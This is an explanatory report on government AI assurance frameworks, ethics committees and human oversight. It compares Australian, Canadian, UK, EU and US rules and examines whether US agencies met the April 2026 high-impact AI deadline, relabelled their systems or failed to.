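# Assurance frameworks, ethics committees and human oversight in government AI: how to judge whether they constrain deployment

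## What governments have promised about their AI

An artificial intelligence (AI) assurance framework is a procedure that a government agency follows to assess an AI system, document the result and approve or refuse the system's use. Since about 2019, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union have adopted rules that require public bodies to assess at least some of their AI. Many governments also have a committee consider the ethics of a proposal and require a person to check the system's output. These are all commitments, meaning statements by a government that bind its own use of AI, from published principles to statutes.

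### What agencies use AI for

The usual definition of AI is broad. It covers any machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, approved this definition in November 2023, and it also appears in the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024).

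Tax authorities use such systems to choose whom to audit. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, describes a typical one at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The system reads large numbers of tax returns and gives the riskiest a score or a recommendation. An official then reviews the output and decides whether to pursue an audit. A mistake by such a system can put an honest taxpayer through an audit or let a dishonest one go.

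Police in England and Wales can use AI to identify an unknown suspect by comparing an image, say from a street camera, with the photographs police take of people in custody. The software returns a list of the most similar faces, which a trained operator reviews (UK government, *How the police use facial recognition*, 2025). Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month against about 19 million custody images, according to a UK government summary of tests on the software.

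AI also helps officials write. The IRS has a system meant to simplify its notices to taxpayers, and an official with a chatbot can ask for a first draft of almost any letter. These uses look less risky, but a letter that misstates a deadline can cost the recipient money.

Much of the AI that agencies run is more routine than this. The IRS inventory includes meeting summaries, translation and help with old computer code. It grew from 10 uses of AI in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* gives a figure of 225 for December 2025. Part of the growth comes from late recording, since GAO found 43 uses that the IRS had begun before August 2022 but entered in its internal inventory only in 2023 or later.

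### The safeguards and their names

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system or organisation, which for AI is trustworthiness. For the audit-selection system, measuring might mean counting how many of the flagged returns contain errors. Evaluating means judging whether that number is good enough, and whether the system flags some groups of taxpayers more than others without good reason. Communicating means giving the findings to whoever has to decide. The definition does not include the decision itself, so an agency could do all three things thoroughly and launch the system regardless of the findings. A proper assurance framework therefore also includes approval or refusal.

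An impact assessment is a documented review of an AI system's possible effects on people, in areas such as equality, human rights and data protection. The agency that wants to use the system usually completes the assessment, so it has an interest in a favourable result.

An AI register is a list of the AI systems an agency uses, which lets outsiders know what there is to ask about. Under the Australian Government framework, agencies should keep a register that gives each system's purpose, intended uses and limitations. US federal agencies call theirs an AI use case inventory.

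"Ethics committee" is a loose name for a working group, panel or board that reviews AI proposals. Most only advise. In the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW), an agency must send its own assessment to a state committee if that assessment still shows a mid-range or higher risk after the agency has taken precautions. The committee receives it "for review and advice", according to the NSW Department of Customer Service's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024), a set of written replies to the state parliament. The requirement to submit an assessment does not settle whether the agency must follow the advice.

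Human oversight comes in two main arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must act before an AI output takes effect, as when the IRS official decides whether to pursue the audit. With a human on the loop, the AI acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. A tax office would have a human on the loop if a voice bot answered callers while a supervisor listened to some of the calls and could switch the bot off.

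Both arrangements rely on people to notice when the machine is wrong, and people are not always good at it. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it. For example, an operator might confirm the top face on the list although the case file shows that the man was in prison on the day of the crime. Australia's framework does not use the term, but it warns that overreliance on AI can lead staff to accept incorrect or biased outputs.

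### How the promises grew

The early commitments were mostly principles. The OECD published its principles for trustworthy AI in 2019, and Australia published eight ethics principles the same year. NSW followed with an ethics policy in 2020. In December 2020 a US executive order set out principles for federal agencies and required them, for the first time, to publish inventories of their AI.

Canada adopted a mandatory procedure almost at once. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. It applies to automated systems that make or support administrative decisions, and it comes with an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Canadian government wiki page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* (GCwiki), the questionnaire helps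 departments understand and manage the risks.

NSW made its assurance framework compulsory in March 2022, after a scandal over automated debt recovery. iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime* reported that, weeks before the announcement, the state's ombudsman had revealed that the revenue office unlawfully used an automated system to recover unpaid debts between 2016 and 2019. No human oversaw the system, and in some cases it emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people. Australia's national framework describes NSW as the first government in the world to mandate an assurance framework for AI. Canada's directive had by then been in force for nearly three years, so the claim is true only if "assurance framework" is read narrowly.

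Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, revised the NSW procedure in 2024 and renamed it the AI Assessment Framework. A later redesign cut the time an assessment takes from days to less than 30 minutes, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*. Low-risk systems go through quickly. High-risk systems, such as a public chatbot that helps people apply for services, need privacy, security and legal checks and go to the review committee. Only the results can show whether the shorter form catches as many problems as the long one did.

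In March 2024 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues instructions to federal agencies on the president's behalf, published *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. JD Supra, a legal briefing website, described it as the first government-wide policy on the subject and said agencies had to have safeguards in place by 1 December 2024. The next administration replaced it in April 2025 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which keeps a list of minimum practices but puts adoption first. The White House announcement (2025) quoted an official who blamed the slow uptake of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

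The European Union's promises are the strongest in form because they are law. Its AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts AI into four levels of risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it bans some practices and treats others as high-risk, including certain systems that control access to essential public services and systems that identify people remotely by their faces or bodies. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties on high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but that summer the Council of the EU announced, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a law that moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027.

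Governments have generally moved from giving advice towards imposing duties, but not steadily. US agencies that prepared for the 2024 memorandum came under a different one about a year after it was issued, and EU residents cannot yet rely on the high-risk rules.

### When a commitment constrains a deployment

A commitment has constrained deployment if it caused an agency to stop, delay or materially change at least one system that the agency wanted and would otherwise have gone ahead with. Dropping a system that hardly anyone in the agency cared about doesn't meet this test, and neither does dropping one because the money ran out.

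The test is deliberately narrow, and a framework may be worth having without passing it. It may teach staff about risk, or leave papers that help a court years later. Jessica Ho, the official who directs technology assurance at Digital NSW, has said the state's framework is "not about stopping the use of AI". That is compatible with the test, since a changed system counts as much as a stopped one. But if the framework works by improving systems, someone should be able to point to the improvements. Ho gives the example of EduChat, a chatbot for schools. Its team used the framework to identify high risks and planned how to reduce them before the launch. This is close to what the test asks for, but the account doesn't include any particular feature that the team altered because of the assessment, and it comes from the office that runs the framework.

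Agencies often answer the question with facts that are easier to establish, the easiest being that a policy exists. The IRS introduced an AI governance policy in February 2026, and the US tax inspector general (TIGTA) then examined five systems used to select audits. All five carried the federal label "high-impact", which marks AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. ExecutiveGov reported that two of the five had no documented impact assessment, although federal rules require one. The IRS had completed the other three assessments under older guidance. A policy can therefore be in force while a system it covers runs without the required assessment, though the missing documents do not show that either system treats anyone unfairly.

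A completed form is only slightly better evidence than a promise. In April 2026, after the deadline in the 2025 memorandum, the Department of Veterans Affairs published entries in nine compliance fields for its 90 high-impact systems in use, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a report from a federal technology news site. Staff could have produced these entries by examining every system and repairing the bad ones, or by typing up whatever they were already doing. To tell which happened, one has to compare each system before and after its assessment.

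Governments also point to the presence of a human reviewer as a safeguard. FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* objects that a reviewer can satisfy a requirement for human review on paper while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. This matters because governments can also use the reviewer's presence to justify lighter scrutiny. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance from the US government's personnel office that treats independent human review as a reason why a hiring tool will generally not count as high-impact.

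Applying the stricter test is hard, mainly because abandoned projects leave few public traces. Of the 126 AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were research that the rules exempt from it. If the agency had refused one of those on ethical grounds, outsiders would probably not hear of it. Public entries can disappear too. After the April deadline, a NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that uses which did not meet the requirements "have been removed", which could mean that NASA switched the systems off or only took them off the list. The Department of Labor said that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short of the standards. This may be a real case of constraint, but the statement would also be true if no use had fallen short, and FedScoop's account gives no number. Veterans Affairs gave more detail. It retired four high-impact systems or moved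 them back to a stage before deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. The timing suggests that the deadline played a part, but the inventory does not give the department's reasons.

The other difficulty is that agencies often drop AI projects for reasons unrelated to ethics or safety. In 2025 the IRS lost many of the staff who worked on AI, and its chief technology officer paused or suspended support for 10 of one team's 11 projects because of limited resources. An official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking tax returns, because there might be nobody left to carry out the audits. We would therefore learn very little about the IRS's commitments by counting the systems it stopped that year.

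A lack of refusals is weak evidence that a framework does not constrain an agency, especially one that proposes few risky systems. A manager who expects the committee to object may never write the proposal, in which case the commitment did constrain the agency but left no record. Another manager may drop the same idea simply because it was poor, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart.

The most convincing evidence is a dated series of documents: a proposal or contract showing that the agency wanted the system, an assessment or test that went badly, and a later decision explicitly based on that result. Auditors can often demand these documents, but a journalist or affected citizen usually has to piece the sequence together from registers, press statements and freedom-of-information requests, and should expect gaps.

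Checking a promise in the order in which it can fail saves effort. The first check is what the commitment says, whom it binds and what follows a breach. The second is whether it covers the system in question, or whether a risk label, a pilot exemption or a waiver (a recorded decision by an authorised official to set a requirement aside) has taken the system out. If the system is covered, the next questions are whether the agency carried out the assessment, what the ethics committee had the power to do about it, and whether the human reviewers correct errors in practice. The last checks are whether a failed test stops the launch, as it ought to, and who outside the agency can compel it to comply. Military AI needs separate attention because civilian rules often leave it out.

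## Reading a commitment: who is bound and what follows a breach

An agency can keep a weak commitment to the letter and still launch whatever it likes. Before investigating what an agency did, it therefore helps to work out what would count as a breach. Five questions are usually enough:

1. Which bodies does the commitment bind?
2. Which systems does it cover, and do these include systems already in use?
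3. What must an agency do before it uses a system?
4. Who may grant an exception?
5. What happens to the agency, or to the system, after a breach?

### Must, should and "wherever practical"

"Must" creates a duty, as does "shall" in EU law. "Should" is advice, so an agency that ignores it has not broken a rule, though it may owe the public an explanation. A qualifier such as "wherever practical" weakens the advice further, because the agency judges what is practical.

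Under the Australian Government framework of 2024, governments "should ensure that, wherever practical", they train AI on accurate and representative data. If a state agency ranked applicants for public housing with a model trained on ten-year-old records from one city, a critic would have to show that better data were practical to get, and even then would have shown only that the agency disregarded advice. The wording on outside scrutiny is softer still. Governments "should also consider oversight mechanisms" such as external review bodies for high-risk settings, so an agency complies if it considers such a body and decides against it.

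A commitment that uses the word "must" can still be too vague to check. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) states that ethical trade-offs are complex and "you must treat them with care", but nobody could prove a breach of that duty. A duty that an outsider can check has to name an act, and preferably a document and a date.

Small changes of verb can also greatly weaken or strengthen a duty. The EU's AI Act originally obliged organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026 they need only "take measures to support" that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' summary, calls this an obligation "of means rather than result". If a benefits officer misreads a risk score, the agency can now cite the course the officer attended as evidence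 that it met the duty. Australia's federal government made its training requirement stricter. Its 2024 policy only "strongly recommended" staff training, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*, and its 2025 policy made training compulsory.

### Australia's two instruments

The Australian, state and territory governments jointly issued the national framework. It applies to all of them, but each writes its own detailed rules. Before using AI, a government should define the purpose, consider alternatives without AI, consult the people affected, assess the likely impact and run a small pilot. The framework has no penalty. It also has no waiver procedure, but has little need for one because most of its contents are advice.

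The framework's firmest wording mostly repeats existing law, for instance that governments "will ensure" their AI complies with anti-discrimination legislation. One of the few new duties is that governments "must ensure incorrect outputs are flagged and addressed", but the framework states no consequence for failing to do so. Someone with a complaint about a state agency will usually have more success using the state's own rules, such as the compulsory assessment in New South Wales.

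Australia's federal government, the Commonwealth, has a firmer instrument for its own agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025). The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises the government on its technology, and the current version of its policy took effect on 15 December 2025. Agencies "must meet the mandatory requirements" only if they are "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", meaning departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. This excludes the National Disability Insurance Agency, which decides how much support disabled Australians receive, because it is a separate legal body.

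The 2024 version only encouraged such corporate bodies to apply the policy, according to Government News' *AI disclosure becomes mandatory for APS*. That version also left out defence, the intelligence agencies and policing where national security was at issue. The current version still has exceptions.

According to a summary by ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers, the new version requires an agency to complete an impact assessment for every use in scope. Early experiments are out of scope unless they create security or privacy risks. A high-risk use also needs a designated board or senior executive to govern it, an annual review, and a report to the DTA on the remaining risks.

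Reporting a risk to the DTA is different from asking its permission. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reports that the 2024 version already required officials to notify the DTA of new high-risk uses, with the stated purpose of "build[ing] visibility" and informing later work on risk. The DTA also warns agencies not to treat its assessment tool "as authorising proposed AI use", and it leaves them responsible for their own decisions. The agency that wants the system therefore also approves it. The policy's published overview mentions neither a penalty for skipping the assessment nor a power for the DTA to stop a launch.

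### Canada's directive and the UK's two documents

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production, and must publish the result. Systems with the highest score need approval to operate from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, instead of the department. In the 2021 text, these duties cover systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so a system from 2018 could keep running without an assessment. After a breach, the Treasury Board may take any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, but it doesn't have to take any.

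The UK's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* is guidance for the whole public sector, and an agency that ignores it breaks no rule. It begins with the instruction that a team "should work through the framework together". Its checkable duties come mostly from elsewhere, such as data protection law. That law requires an organisation to assess the data protection risks before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights, so an agency that skips the assessment breaks the law.

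The binding document is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. Central government departments "must use" it, and so must arm's length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) that serve or regularly deal with the public. The government only recommends the standard to councils, although they make many of the decisions that affect people most directly, such as those on housing and social care.

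The standard only requires agencies to publish, so an agency could comply by accurately describing a harmful tool. Even though the duty is limited, compliance began slowly. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 published records in January 2025, about a year after the government made the standard compulsory for departments. That count is nearly two years old, and it can't show the rate of compliance because outsiders don't know how many tools ought to have a record.

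### What the EU AI Act requires of public bodies

The AI Act is a statute, and its Articles 26 and 27 apply to "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, rather than "providers", which build or sell it. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for a disability pension and assessing a child's reading ability, both of which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has studied.

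Article 26, as published in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. The staff who oversee the system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", which complements the duty in Article 14 to design systems so that people can oversee them. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the regulator and "shall suspend the use of that system". An agency that monitors its systems poorly will find few reasons to suspend them.

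In addition, if public authorities find that a high-risk system is missing from the EU's database, "they shall not use that system". This rule is unusually easy to enforce because a system is either in the database or not, and the consequence applies directly to the system's use. The public can search most of the database, but not the entries on policing and migration. The 2025 US memorandum similarly requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the minimum safeguards unless an official grants a waiver.

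Article 27 covers the time before launch. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. AI in critical infrastructure is exempt. The assessment has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long the agency will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face
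- how people will oversee the system
- what the agency will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The agency then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act. The agency may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider. Since July 2026 it may also refer to its data protection assessment or include parts of it.

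Article 27 doesn't require the regulator to approve the assessment, and it sets no level of harm at which the agency must abandon the system. An agency could write that its system will probably refuse some disabled people a pension by mistake, describe a complaints procedure, submit the form and launch. The assessment would constrain the launch only if the agency or the regulator acted on it.

Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, and that a public authority's decision to assess more deeply, or not to deploy AI at all, lies outside the scope of EU law. If that is right, a vendor could not use the EU's internal market rules to challenge an authority's refusal to deploy AI.

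Article 46 lets the regulator allow a high-risk system into use before the usual checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The agency may then be exempt from the duty to submit its assessment. Few of the instruments here give a body outside the agency the power to grant such an exception.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The reasons it gives are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their regulators. The dates are now:

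- **2 February 2025:** the bans on certain practices began.
- **2 August 2025:** the rules on penalties took effect.
- **2 December 2027:** Articles 26 and 27 start to apply to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which covers public benefits, policing, migration and education among others.
- **2 August 2028:** Article 26 starts to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.
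- **2 August 2030:** older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply.
- **31 December 2030:** the same goes for older AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as the Schengen Information System.

Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out the rule for older systems. Under that rule, a welfare agency that starts to score claimants for fraud in October 2027 has no duties under Articles 26 and 27 until August 2030, unless somebody significantly changes the system's design. But an agency that starts in January 2028 with a new system must do its assessment first.

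The European Union also explains in the law's recitals, its statement of reasons, that the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market. An agency could apparently buy a product in 2029 that was launched in 2027 and unchanged since, and still have until August 2030 to comply. This gives vendors and agencies a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

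A second postponement is possible, but the law doesn't provide for one. Legal 500 points out that the legislator chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards.

### Whether public bodies can be fined

Public authorities can be fined under the EU AI Act in some countries, if the national legislature allows it. Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* has the amended text. A banned practice can cost up to €35 million and a breach of Article 26 up to €15 million, with higher limits for large companies. But each member state decides "to what extent administrative fines may be imposed on public authorities", so a state could choose not to fine them at all. The ceilings are much lower for the EU's own institutions, at €1.5 million for banned practices and €750,000 for anything else, according to the law firm CMS.

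Article 27, which requires the rights assessment, is not among the provisions that carry a fine of up to €15 million. Member states must still provide penalties for any infringement of the Act, but these may be warnings or other non-monetary measures. Oddly, an agency in a country that fines its public bodies could be fined up to €15 million for using an unregistered system, while the penalty for skipping the rights assessment would depend on national law.

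It is also unclear how much a fine would deter a ministry. The money moves from one public budget to another, and the manager who skipped the assessment doesn't pay it. An order to switch the system off would probably worry that manager more. Anyone may complain to the regulator about a suspected breach, and people seriously affected by a high-risk system have a right to an explanation of its role. The text alone doesn't show how far regulators and courts can compel an agency.

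### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Systems covered | Before use | Exceptions | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's national framework (2024) | Australian, state and territory governments, mostly as advice | All AI, with more care for higher risk | Should assess impact, pilot and test | No procedure | No stated consequence |
| Commonwealth policy (2025) | Non-corporate federal bodies | AI uses in scope; most early experiments are out | Must complete an impact assessment; the agency approves its own use | Some bodies are outside the policy | Its overview names no penalty |
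| Canada's directive (2021 text) | Federal departments | Automated decision systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020 | Must assess and publish; ministers approve the highest-impact systems | National security systems are outside the directive | Any measure under the Financial Administration Act, at ministers' discretion |
| *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (UK) | Nobody; it advises the public sector | All data and AI projects | Should complete a self-assessment | None needed | None, unless another law applies |
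| UK transparency standard | Central departments and public-facing arm's length bodies | Algorithmic tools in decision-making | Must publish a record; no approval | A separate policy lists them | No stated penalty |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Public bodies that use high-risk AI, and others | High-risk systems from December 2027; older public-sector ones by August 2030 | Must assess, notify the regulator and use only registered systems | Regulator, in emergencies | Suspension for risk; fines if national law allows |

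### Soft rules and deadlines

Governments have good reasons to prefer advice to law. They can change advice quickly. The DTA replaced its AI policy after 15 months, whereas the EU needed a new statute to move a date. Advice also suits a changing technology better, since detailed duties written for software that scores tax returns may fit a chatbot badly. The Australian governments defend their framework on this ground, saying that the "scale and nature of AI developments can be uncertain".

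Strict consequences may also discourage candour. If admitting that a system is high-risk leads to months of delay or a fine, a manager has a reason to call it low-risk, or not to call it AI at all. Staff may report problems sooner under a gentler regime, but even a soft framework gives people some reason to hide a system, because the high-risk label brings extra work and unwelcome attention.

Strict laws can also require too much. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act makes excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only allowed more time without fixing this.

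A duty with no penalty for breach is likely to give way to a deadline. If a minister has announced a new service for 1 July and the impact assessment needs another six weeks, delaying the launch would embarrass the minister, but nobody would be penalised for a late assessment. The team will probably launch and plan to finish the assessment afterwards, without anyone acting in bad faith. The missing assessments at the IRS fit this pattern, though the agency's staff losses could also explain them.

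Duties backed by sanctions can also be delayed. The EU's duties for high-risk AI carried fines, but legislators still postponed them when the standards were late. They had to do so by public vote and publish their reasons, and readers can look up the new date. By contrast, an agency that quietly skips a recommended assessment may leave no public record.

Soft rules are easiest to justify for the content of an assessment, such as which tests suit which kind of model, because that changes with the technology. They are much harder to justify for a short, fixed duty to complete an assessment and publish it before launch. A government could make that duty binding, forbid the use of any system without a published assessment, and leave the rest to guidance. Agencies might still hide systems, so the rule would work only if someone outside the agency could find the ones it had failed to list.

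## Checking that a system is covered: inventories, risk labels, pilots and waivers

Even a strict duty does not protect people from AI systems it doesn't cover. The US federal government is the best place to see how systems end up uncovered, because its agencies publish lists of their AI with a risk label on most entries. Agencies also had until April 2026 to bring the riskiest uses up to standard or switch them off, so a reader can compare the lists from before and after the deadline.

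### What the rules demand of high-impact AI

The rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. That includes effects on privacy, health, public safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. A program that identifies a suspect's face for the police would normally qualify, but one that transcribes staff meetings would not.

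OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, detecting fraud against government services, and screening job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption, but only in writing.

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

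1. Test the system before launch and plan how to reduce the risks. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code has to test from outside, for instance by sending the system queries and checking the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment before launch. It covers the purpose, the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
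3. Monitor the system in use for failures and harm.
4. Train the staff who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public send feedback, again where appropriate.

The memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. An agency whose high-impact use does not comply "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The duty applies to old systems as well as new ones, so it is stricter on that point than the EU's AI Act. But according to a footnote, the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a citizen who discovers a breach cannot use the memorandum alone to demand compliance.

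None of this applies to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the seven practices for their other AI either, though OMB encourages them to. The definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a fraud score based on a formula that an official wrote by hand is not covered, however much harm it does.

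### Four ways out

Even when the memorandum covers a system, the agency can use it without following the seven practices or without drawing notice to it. The agency can leave the system off the inventory, decide that it is not high-impact, run it as a pilot, or get a waiver from its chief AI officer, who oversees the agency's AI.

A system left off the inventory is still subject to the rules, but outsiders won't know to ask about it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires civilian agencies to list every AI use that is in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired. They may leave out national security systems and most research, and they may report 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents, as a group. They may also remove from the public version anything that freedom-of-information law would let them withhold, but they may not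 withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or a breach of the law, or to avoid embarrassment.

In practice the lists have been unreliable. In December 2023 GAO compared the inventories of 20 agencies with the official instructions and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. A few months later GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not check whether its entries were AI, and that one of its two cybersecurity entries was not. GAO's latest review of that department, in February 2026, found the required information in place. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that GAO looked at whether the fields had entries and did not establish whether the systems work accurately. According to the same article, an earlier audit by the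 department's inspector general found 66 uses on the internal list that officials had kept off the public one without a formal justification.

Inventories can omit important systems. The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms, signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The agency's first inventory, published in March, did not include the pilot. Its inspector general judged the tool high-impact, but managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", according to the advisory quoted in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the managers at least owed a written explanation. The agency accepted all the inspector general's recommendations, including one to find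 a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

An inventory can also be out of date. In August 2026, the FBI's chief AI officer said the bureau had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). A spokesperson said the additional uses would appear in the next annual inventory. Some of the gap may be real growth since January, and some may be uses that the bureau will never list publicly. The Justice Department, the FBI's parent agency, acknowledges that it withholds some information under legal restrictions, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

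The second way a system can avoid coverage is for an official to decide that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition. No one outside the agency has to agree, but the official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification where the law allows.

The pilot exemption applies to trials of a "proposed" use that are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer. People who encounter the system must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption is sensible in principle, since it is hard to learn how a tool performs without trying it. Its weakness is that the memorandum sets no maximum length for a pilot and doesn't require the agency to publish the certification.

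A waiver is the most demanding of the four exits. The chief AI officer must decide personally, in writing and on the basis of a risk assessment for that system, that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify it again each year and publish a summary. If the agency withholds the system from the public list, it must still publish how many such systems have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each. These requirements make a waiver the easiest exit to audit and probably the least attractive to an agency, which can instead remove all seven duties at once by deciding, with only a written note, that the system isn't high-impact.

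### What happened on 3 April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline, and compared their updated inventories with the earlier ones. Some agencies had met the requirements, some had relabelled their systems, and others hadn't finished.

| Agency | What it did or said | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | Gave no number; its list has one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
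| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short | Its one high-impact use had no completed independent review, and its monitoring was unfinished |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Published no reasons for the four changes |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, though a spokesperson said it had decommissioned nothing | Its other two high-impact uses had no information on appeals |
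| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Its one high-impact use in operation did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled two office assistants at a national laboratory as not high-impact | Did not answer FedScoop |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use | Its list has no risk labels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not answer and posted no update | Everything |

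The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, so they had nothing to do by the deadline. The Small Business Administration's answer looks doubtful given the fraud pilot.

If the deadline constrained any agency, the best examples are the unspecified number of pauses at Labor and the four changes at Veterans Affairs. But in FedScoop's account, no agency named a working system that it had switched off for failing one of the seven practices. Relabelling was at least as visible as stopping, although some of it was probably right. Energy's two relabelled uses were Microsoft's general-purpose Copilot tools, and an assistant that helps staff write and search is rarely the principal basis of a decision about anybody. Relabelling is hard to assess when an agency does it in the month of the deadline, because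 a justified correction then looks the same as an attempt to avoid the requirements.

The duty to discontinue seems to have had little effect on agencies that were simply late. The IRS agreed to supply its missing impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to ExecutiveGov. Managers there said that as of July they had received no guidance from the Treasury on how to carry out the memorandum. When Justice published its inventory in January, the FBI had completed none of the safeguards for any of its nine high-impact uses in operation. By August the department had posted no update, so the public cannot tell whether the bureau has since finished the work.

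Waivers were rare. The Energy Department reported one for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. According to the inventory entry, the chief AI officer waived the independent review and told OMB. But the entry also labels the tool as not high-impact, which would mean the review wasn't required. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that tracks these inventories, expects more waivers as agencies develop their approach.

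### How often departments use the label

The share of entries labelled high-impact varies enormously, as FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* found for the 2025 inventories:

| Department | Share of entries labelled high-impact |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | Under 1% (2 of nearly 450) |

Some of this reflects what the departments do. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its high-impact uses include software that helps to review colonoscopies and breast exams. But Health and Human Services (HHS) also does a great deal of medical work, and OMB's definition explicitly includes human health and safety. HHS labelled only two uses high-impact, and both were still in development, so by its own labels none of its working systems had to meet the minimum practices. NASA's share is as low, at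 one use in 425, but that is less surprising for an agency that mostly studies space.

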